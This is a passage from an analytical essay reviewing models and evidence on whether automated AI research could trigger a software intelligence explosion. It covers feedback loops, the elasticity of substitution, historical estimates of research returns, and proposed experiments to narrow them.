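Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company whose training becomes twice as efficient can train a smarter model in the same time, or an equally smart one in half the time. It can therefore use some of its gains to shorten training as research speeds up. In his median case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. A sixth doubling then halves the training time to match, so progress still accelerates but takes about 20% longer to do so.

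Retraining has a larger effect on the most extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, the extra doubling makes the process take twice as long.

The delay is also longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have begun to shorten their training runs. Davidson modelled this case with software improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. Without retraining, the equations reached infinity in about five months. With retraining, they took about 16 months if the first run lasted 100 days, and about 10 months if it lasted 30. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take three months when the explosion begins. This is compatible with three years of progress in four months, because those four months could come late in the explosion, when training runs have become short.

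Researchers can make some improvements without training a new model, such as giving an existing one better tools, making it cheaper to run or training it further on particular skills. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. Davidson's answer also depends on spreading a training run over enough chips to finish it sooner, and he accepts that the delay could be much longer if that proves impossible. Present evidence gives good reason to expect retraining to slow a takeoff by months, or perhaps a year or two, but little reason to expect it to prevent one.

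### Three feedback loops

If software can't sustain the acceleration alone, AI could still improve its own hardware. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough odds for three loops, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles:

| Loop | What AI does | Chance of accelerating alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and ways to use models | 50% | – |
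| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the equipment to make them | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Builds more chip factories, using robots | 80% | 90% |

The odds for chip technology are higher because, as in Davidson's earlier estimates, r has so far been higher for chips than for software. The case for chip production is simpler. Once robots can do all the work, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so production grows at a steady rate. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless the difficulty of obtaining raw materials increases faster than technology improves.

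Human population growth is a precedent for a loop that accelerates over a long period. More people produced more food and more ideas about how to grow it. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. That acceleration has since ended, and Forethought expects every AI loop to slow down too as it approaches physical limits.

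When loops run together, their r values add up, so a loop too weak to accelerate by itself can still contribute. But the loops' odds of accelerating are not independent, because all three get weaker if greater intelligence turns out to help research little.

The software feedback loop is the fastest but also the least likely to sustain itself. Forethought's estimates imply about an even chance that software progress would fade without more or better chips, in which case the supply of compute would again help determine the timing. This is compatible with the 60% chance of three years' progress in one year, because a large immediate speed-up can produce that much progress even if the pace then declines.

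### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues published the broadest statement of the software case on 28 September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also took part. Their involvement shows that the idea has serious support among people who build AI, but the paper isn't independent confirmation of Forethought's argument, because Eth and Davidson are also among its authors.

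To suggest how much an automated workforce could matter, the paper considers the reverse. If there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. The paper also estimates that after full automation, efficiency gains at the current rate would enlarge the research workforce 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

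The paper then considers four frictions that could stop the explosion:

- Diminishing returns. The authors think the evidence suggests that rising difficulty would not prevent an explosion, but they base this on limited data and simplified models.
- Compute and data. They call the evidence on experiment compute mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace. Models can practise on problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check, but biology may still require slow experiments in the real world.
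- Tasks that resist automation. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation could overcome them, but the authors have no data on which tasks will remain or how much they will hold up the rest.
- Processes that take time, above all training runs. Here the authors have no direct evidence on how much progress would slow.

They conclude that a coherent path to a software explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. They do not claim that an explosion is likely, and they offer no probability.

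They calculate how fast an explosion could be if no other frictions slowed it. Better software now doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on λ, which Chan and colleagues set at 1.40, with β at 1.01. When λ is above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden instead use a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of one and a half. Forecasters who agree on r, and so on whether an explosion occurs, can still disagree by a factor of two on how long it takes. The calculation also leaves out any immediate jump from putting millions of automated researchers to work, which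 would shorten the time and accounts for much of the progress in Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

On the software view, the largest remaining uncertainty about the date is when full automation will happen. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months. Many AI research projects take no longer than that, but automating individual projects would not necessarily automate everything an AI company's researchers do.

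## The view that the whole economy must be automated first

Even if AI could carry out any research project, people might still have to choose the projects or check the results. Economists who study automation pay most attention to these remaining human tasks. If the tasks are essential and people get better at them only slowly, they limit how fast the whole economy can grow, however fast the machines improve. On this view, growth can't explode until AI has taken over almost every task in the economy, which will probably take decades.

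### Complementary tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones presented this argument at a conference in 2017. They suggested treating AI as the next phase of the automation that began with steam and electricity, so that history can serve as a guide to its effects. Their model divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. The tasks are *complements*, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with free ingredients still needs cooks. As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts towards the tasks that are still slow and expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Overall growth then depends more and more on the slow tasks, although it can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

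The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for it:

ceiling on output, relative to today = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

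Here s is the share of spending on tasks that become free. Suppose tasks worth 90% of spending become free, while people carry on with the other 10% as before. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a ceiling of ten times today's output. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the ceiling is only 2.7 times today's output. The table shows how output approaches the ceiling as machines do more of the automated 90%.

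| Output of the automated tasks | Total output, σ = 0.3 | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 2.6 times | 5.3 times | 6.8 times |
| 100 times | 2.7 times | 9.2 times | 28 times |
| Unlimited | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The choice of σ makes little difference while machines are only twice as productive, but a very large one later. Data from the early stages of automation are therefore of little use for estimating the ceiling.

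The example also leaves out the displaced workers. If people did all the tasks at first, and everyone displaced moved to the remaining tenth, those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and the three ceilings would rise to 27, 100 and 1,000 times today's output. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives the last of these ceilings when AI does 90% of tasks, because its exponent of 3 is equivalent to σ = 0.67. Much of his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is due to the value of σ.

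### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. He and Tonetti apply the formula to two kinds of work that AI might take over. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely makes up perhaps a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 18% if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

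Jones's published essay has a similar example, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. In this example, GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of all inputs. Under the formula above, this implies an even lower σ of about 0.2. Both calculations assume that the displaced workers add nothing to output elsewhere.

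These one-off gains don't show how growth changes over time, so Jones and Tonetti also studied how automation has worked in the past. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In the United States, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) between then and 2023.

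They then simulate two future scenarios with a model in which automation produces more ideas, and those ideas improve machines, which leads to more automation. The first scenario continues the historical pattern of US business as a whole. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | History continues | Computer pace everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
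| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Strength of the feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Later outcome | Income per person in 2060 is 13% above the old trend | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Φ (phi) plays the same role for the whole economy as r does for software. Above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Jones and Tonetti show that it is roughly

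Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. In the scenario where history continues, this gives a Φ of almost exactly 1. With Davidson's σ of 0.67 and the other numbers unchanged, it would be about 1.9, and growth would explode in that scenario too. Jones and Tonetti would have to re-estimate the other numbers to use a different σ, so this is only a rough indication, but it shows how much their "slow" scenario depends on strong complementarity.

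In the scenario where history continues, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether people always keep 3% of tasks or machines take over everything. In the long run, growth explodes if machines take over everything, but falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, if people keep that 3%.

The figures are still changing. In the paper's January 2026 version, output in the main simulation was 19% above trend by 2060. Jones and Tonetti warned then that the results might change when they improved their estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over, which they made by asking ChatGPT and call a "heroic measurement". The computer scenario has since become faster, with growth reaching 13% by 2040 in Jones's slides from May 2026. His summary is that growth could explode, "but slowly".

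Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does. The post also disputes the model's fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new tasks, but if every task is essential, a new one only adds another possible bottleneck. They instead treat an invention like the tractor as a new way to do an old task, such as tilling the soil.

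Another limitation, more important for AI, is that research in the model uses the same mix of goods as everything else, so a single process automates both research and ordinary production. The simulations therefore assume that the two advance together, and can't test the software view's prediction that AI will automate AI research first and the rest of the economy later. The computer scenario also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, twice the historical rate, so it is better read as an experiment than as a forecast.

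I think the most important result is that Jones and Tonetti's model, although built around weak links, still produces a singularity by 2060 under its faster assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to their views on bottlenecks. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, bottlenecks mostly delay a growth explosion, and they prevent one only if some essential tasks are never automated.

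### Broad automation

Ege Erdil reaches a similar conclusion from very different expectations about AI. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with him at Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they expect the economy eventually to double every year or two, but still think an intelligence explosion is implausible. Besiroglu compared the phrase to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", since engines were only one of many things that had to improve together.

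Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run Anthropic and Google DeepMind and expect AI to change the world mainly through research and development (R&D). Their first argument, as *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises it, is that R&D has historically contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth. Most of the rest came from sources such as more and better equipment for each worker.

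Their other argument is that companies would put AI to work throughout the economy at about the time it became able to replace researchers. Besides reasoning, most of a researcher's tasks require acting independently, working with images and other kinds of data, and staying coherent through a long project. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total than research.

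Broad use would in turn make AI better. Besides chips, AI needs factories, power plants and experience of many kinds of work, and a company can't get these by improving algorithms alone. One of Cunningham and colleagues' models includes this feedback loop, with higher output paying for more compute and data collection. Epoch AI's GATE model has a similar loop but leaves out data collection.

People who accept this argument still disagree about the date. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060, and Barnett's is 2035 to 2040. Erdil doubts that AI will soon handle routine physical tasks or show common sense, while Barnett is more impressed by the pace of progress.

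The historical argument is about value, and it doesn't rule out a software explosion. AI research could accelerate while it was still a small part of the economy, just as the computer industry improved far faster than other industries without ever being most of GDP. The claim about the order of automation is a stronger objection, because it implies that any AI able to replace AI researchers could also replace other workers. Part of that claim is now less convincing. AI can complete much longer tasks than it could in early 2025, so staying coherent is a weaker obstacle. AI research also takes place almost entirely on computers, so an AI can do it without being able to do physical work such as repairing a roof.

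### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden transition. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

They separate four stages: inventing AI methods, building products from them, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work to take full advantage. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up the first stage, but the others have their own limits. Developers have to find out where their products fail in the real world, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. Hospitals and courts can't simply adopt whatever scores highest on a test. Organisations also change slowly. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because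 owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that as AI does more of the work, more jobs will consist of deciding what it should do, monitoring it and correcting it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the need for people to verify the results could prevent a singularity. The cost of human checking would then limit growth, however cheap AI labour became.

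The historical record suggests that adoption will be slow. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electric power, antibiotics and computers. Near-term forecasts are also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and another by Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.7 points. These estimates depend heavily on which tasks researchers extrapolate from, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI.

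Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about what happens after a method works, so new AI abilities don't refute it. This also makes it less relevant to a software explosion, because an AI company can use its model for research without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the money and chips that come from a growing economy, but it would do little to slow a loop of AI improving AI inside the company.

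### The reply from growth economics

Tom Davidson later worked with three economists on a model that connects research to the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors such as software, chip design and the rest of the economy. It calls these sectors an innovation network because progress in one can raise the productivity of research in the others.

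Two feedback loops run through the network. In the technological loop, better software and better chips supply more AI labour, which does more research on software and chips. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more chips and research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research.

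A simplified example shows how sectors can reinforce each other. Suppose that r for software is 0.8, so a software explosion would fade on its own. Suppose also that doubling chip research effort doubles compute per dollar five times, as Davidson earlier estimated, and that AI does all software research but only 5% of chip research. If the AI workforce doubles, software efficiency goes through 0.8 doublings and compute goes through 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 doublings. The workforce is software efficiency times compute, so it grows by 1.05 doublings, slightly more than the initial doubling. Progress therefore accelerates, even without the economic loop.

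The strengths of separate loops add up, as in Forethought's account. Cunningham and colleagues explain in their related framework that each loop's strength is the product of all the effects around it.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain account of the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that, with past estimates of returns to research, growth in the model becomes explosive once AI does only 13% of workers' tasks in every sector. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has had by far the highest returns.

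Just above the threshold, output could still take many decades to become infinite. The paper therefore also simulates a stronger case, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. With values based on recent trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

The six years begin only once software research is fully automated, so they measure how long the takeoff lasts but not when it will start. Both this result and the 13% threshold assume that σ equals 1. At that value, enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human work, and output has no upper limit. The authors acknowledge that this assumption leaves out the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti focus on.

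History gives a reason to doubt the assumption. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If σ were 1 and tasks were about equally important, the share of income going to the owners of machines would have risen by a similar amount, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. As machines took over more tasks, those tasks became so cheap that the machine owners' share of income grew only a little, as happens when tasks are complements. This evidence depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates of what machines could do in 1950, but the gap between a rise of 48 percentage points and one of 7 is large.

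Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion. If AI labour is added only to tasks that are already automated, each addition is worth less and growth fades, which they call "endogenous dampening". But AI can also take over new tasks, which raises the ceiling on output. With σ = 0.5 and the amount of human work on the remaining tasks unchanged, the ceiling is 10 times today's output when AI does 90% of tasks, 20 times at 95% and 40 times at 97.5%, doubling each time the share of tasks left to humans halves. With σ = 0.3, each halving raises the ceiling by only about 35%.

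If the halvings come at regular intervals, the ceiling rises at a steady rate. For growth to keep accelerating, the halvings have to come faster and faster, or AI has to take over the last task. This is what Davidson and colleagues mean when they say bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that this is possible, since growth explodes in their own computer scenario. The two pairs of loops differ mainly in how fast tasks pass from people to machines, and neither model explains what determines that speed for AI.

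### The last tasks

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks could hold down GDP without affecting AI research. To rule out a software explosion, defenders of the weak-links argument have to show that some essential tasks inside AI research will still need people. Tadepalli applies Aghion and colleagues' model to AI research, with compute in place of machinery. One such task may be deciding which hypothesis to test, which Jones says people must still do. Another may be checking results, although computers can already check many results in mathematics and programming.

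They also have to show that these tasks are strong complements to the rest. If AI does 99% of research and people do the last 1% as before, the formula caps research output at about seven times its present level with σ = 0.3, and at 100 times with σ = 0.5. Either cap rules out a singularity. But a company that did 100 times as much research could make years of progress in months, even if much of the extra effort were duplicated, and that would count as an intelligence explosion.

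Those who expect an explosion have to show that AI will take over the remaining tasks at an increasing pace, even though those tasks remain because they have been the hardest to automate. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks left to people in US business has halved about every 40 years since 1950, and in their computer scenario it initially halves about every 17 years. For an economy-wide singularity to occur within a few years of automated software research, that share would have to halve in a year or two, and then faster still, unless tasks turn out to be much easier to substitute for one another than they have been so far.

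## Does AI research get harder faster than AI speeds it up?

If AI takes over all the research at an AI company, human labour no longer limits the pace of research, but the research keeps getting harder. On the software view, progress could still accelerate. This requires r to be above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. No company has fully automated its research yet, so estimates of r come from years when people did the work.

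### Estimating r from history

In the idea-production equation, software efficiency grows at the rate δ L^λ A^(−β). If this rate has stayed constant, the growth in research effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. It follows that

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In practice, this means counting doublings. If efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, r is 1.5.

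Research can get harder without progress slowing, as computer chips show. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of the workforce. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades, or about five times for each doubling of the workforce, so r for chips is roughly 5. Forethought gives similar values of r for compute per dollar, about 7 historically and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

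Estimates for software are lower. The first five below come from *Estimating Idea Production*. Anson Ho, who co-wrote that paper, later worked with Parker Whitfill on the other three, which Chan and colleagues use.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
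| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill | 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |

The ranges are 90% intervals, except the one for chess, which is a 95% interval. Seven of the eight central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1.

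Chess is the exception, and it has the best data. Chess programs have ratings, so researchers can track their improvement over time, whereas for the AI subfields they have little more than an average growth rate. *Estimating Idea Production* also warns that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overestimates r substantially in chess. Even the better chess estimate can't rule out that progress attracted researchers as well as resulting from their work.

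Research effort is even harder to measure. Ho and Whitfill estimated it from the papers published in each field, but ideas move between fields. Work on computer vision, for example, contributed a lot to language models. Chan and colleagues note that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people who contributed, while a broad one includes people who didn't. Either error distorts the estimate of r if the miscounted group grew at a different rate from the rest.

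Tadepalli instead measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Software efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year on the same paper's central estimate, which gives an r of 1.07. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise r to 4.4. Counting experiment compute as part of research effort would lower r to 0.8. The choice of what counts as research effort can therefore move r across the threshold.

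Compute also grew rapidly throughout these years. When the number of researchers and the amount of compute increase together, it is hard to tell from the data which of them produced the gains. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias estimates of r upwards, because some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from compute.

### What different values of r would mean

Suppose λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

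| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | Never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 4 months | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 4.6 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 9 days | 1.8 years |

This calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that r keeps its value through infinitely many doublings, so it is not a forecast. At r = 1.2, the first ten doublings make software a thousand times as efficient and take a little over three years. All the remaining doublings take another 17 months in total. If r fell below 1 at any point, as it must when software approaches its limits, the acceleration would end.

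Chan and colleagues calculate in the same way that progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three subfields to get λ and β, which give an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, so the pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

Only a value of r above the threshold leads to a singularity, but paths just above and just below it would be hard to tell apart for several years. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold improvement takes about six years if r is 0.95 and a little over four if r is 1.05.

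### How fast software improves

All of these estimates depend on how quickly software has improved, which is usually measured by the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Ho also co-wrote, estimates an improvement of roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The study tested for a change of pace by comparing the years before and after several cutoff dates, but it had too little data to detect a small one. This weakens estimates of r, because the simple formula assumes a constant pace.

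*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and four colleagues, estimates that AI software improves about sixfold a year. They use many benchmarks to place models on a single scale of ability. Models in the same family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, share a training recipe and differ mainly in size and compute, so their scores show how much ability extra compute adds. Any improvement among leading models that extra compute doesn't explain must come from better software. Chan and colleagues take their starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months from this estimate.

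The sixfold figure rests on three LLaMA families with four models each. Two families imply improvements of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Ho and his colleagues were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

In a later article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho reviewed the available estimates. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He included gains from post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant or teaches it to reason, which most studies largely miss. But he also accepted Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good software at any given date. Without that assumption, the rate might be as little as a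 ninth of the original estimate.

Tadepalli adds a measure that fits the feedback loop better because it concerns the compute needed to *run* a model rather than train one. In a small group of open models, the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

Dividing each of these rates by the growth in staff at leading AI companies shows how much depends on the choice:

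| Measure of software progress | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2.7 |

These values aren't independent estimates of r, because they all use the same figure for staff growth, which was measured only since late 2022. But they show why faster software progress makes an explosion look more likely. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, r exceeds 1 only if software improves faster than that.

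Tadepalli's central estimate is just above that line, partly because some weight goes to a much lower figure for improvements that work equally well at any scale. The 95% interval for r is 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both an r above 1 and AI taking over the remaining research tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. The first fails more often than the second, so in the model slow efficiency gains are a likelier obstacle than tasks AI can't do. The paper warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

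### Better data and larger scale

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI's review suggests that much of the measured progress did not come from a steady supply of new algorithms.

One source of efficiency gains is better data. Developers used to train on raw text from the web, but they now filter it heavily, pay experts to write examples and have AI models generate more. In *distillation*, a small model learns from a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold by the usual measure. However, someone had to train the larger model first, so the gain is little guide to how much compute a developer would need to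 train a model better than any that exists. Counting such gains makes estimates of r too high for work at the frontier.

A count of AI researchers also leaves out many of the people who produce training data, because they work for outside suppliers. If their numbers grew faster than those of researchers, r is lower than estimated. But AI could keep improving data without a growing stock of chips, so data is a more promising route to a software explosion than algorithms that need ever larger training runs.

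Scale is the other explanation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older language models and tested what each later invention contributed. Most inventions saved less than half the compute. Because the savings overlapped, the inventions together delivered a 7.9-fold improvement, not the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Earlier research had attributed a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 to algorithms.

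Much of the gap disappears if some inventions save more compute in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a total improvement of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that improvement.

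This makes the measured rate of progress depend on the starting point. If a company trained one unchanging Transformer design with more compute every year, its software would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Researchers who used the LSTM comparison would credit the company's staff with progress that came entirely from buying chips, and their estimate of r would be too high.

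It is unclear how much too high the estimate of r is. Without the two scale-dependent changes, Gundlach and colleagues' figures leave only a 2.6-fold improvement in eleven years, which would put r at about 0.1. That is too low, because the Transformer was a real discovery, and a company with a large, fixed stock of chips would still have gained enormously from adopting it. But the company could have made that gain only once, and it might have struggled to recognise the Transformer's value without large experiments.

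Gundlach and colleagues also apply the result at scales up to about five orders of magnitude larger than the LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. They didn't test new datasets or anything invented after 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI points out in its review that models had improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

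### Which way the corrections point

The main corrections to the historical estimates push in both directions:

| Correction | Effect on r |
|---|---|
| Software improved six- to tenfold a year instead of threefold | Raises it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Most studies omit post-training and tools | Raises it, perhaps by up to a factor of 2 |
| Efficiency misses some new abilities | Raises it, perhaps by up to a factor of 2 |
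| Growing compute produced part of the gains | Lowers it |
| Distilled models seem cheaper than they are | Lowers it at the frontier |
| Ideas came from people outside the field | Raises or lowers it, depending on how fast their numbers grew |

The two factors of 2 are rough judgments by Forethought, which combined them with the historical estimates to get a range of 1 to 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips would stop growing in a pure software explosion. These adjustments are as large as the differences between the original estimates, and none was measured directly. They also overlap, since a faster measured rate may already include some post-training, so multiplying them all together would be a mistake.

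The objection that the equation treats research labour as a headcount also applies to estimates of r. Chan and colleagues point out that if exceptional researchers are irreplaceable, gains in ability would expand the workforce by more than the estimates allow, and r would be higher. They also caution that economists have tested the equation mainly on economies growing by a few percent a year, far more slowly than in an explosion. In particular, the equation allows unlimited researchers to make unlimited progress at once, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

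After his review, Ho thought a software explosion was less likely than he had before, but he still gave about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. The evidence suggests that r is somewhere around 1, but we can't yet tell from it whether r is above or below 1. It is therefore too weak to justify dismissing a singularity because of diminishing returns or expecting one because of the historical record.

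### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill doubt that further analysis of the same historical data would help much, so they propose experiments:

- Control which algorithms and which data go into each training run, to learn how much of past progress came from data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software.
- Try new algorithms at several scales, to see whether gains in small training runs carry over to large ones.

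The random budgets would separate the effects of people and chips, which historical data can't do because the two grew together. The most informative tests of scale would need training runs nearly as large as those for the largest models, which few organisations outside the leading companies can afford.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is already a small version of such an experiment. Participants try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. The fixed hardware and target remove the effect of growing compute. METR recommends contests of this kind because their records give a rough idea of how much human effort went into the progress. Some speedups reduce training time without saving computation, but *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that these played a fairly minor role.

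METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the training time once more would cost about $170,000. The price will probably rise along the way, and how quickly it rises determines r. However, a contest on eight chips can't reveal inventions that help only in very large models, so its r could differ from that of a leading AI company.

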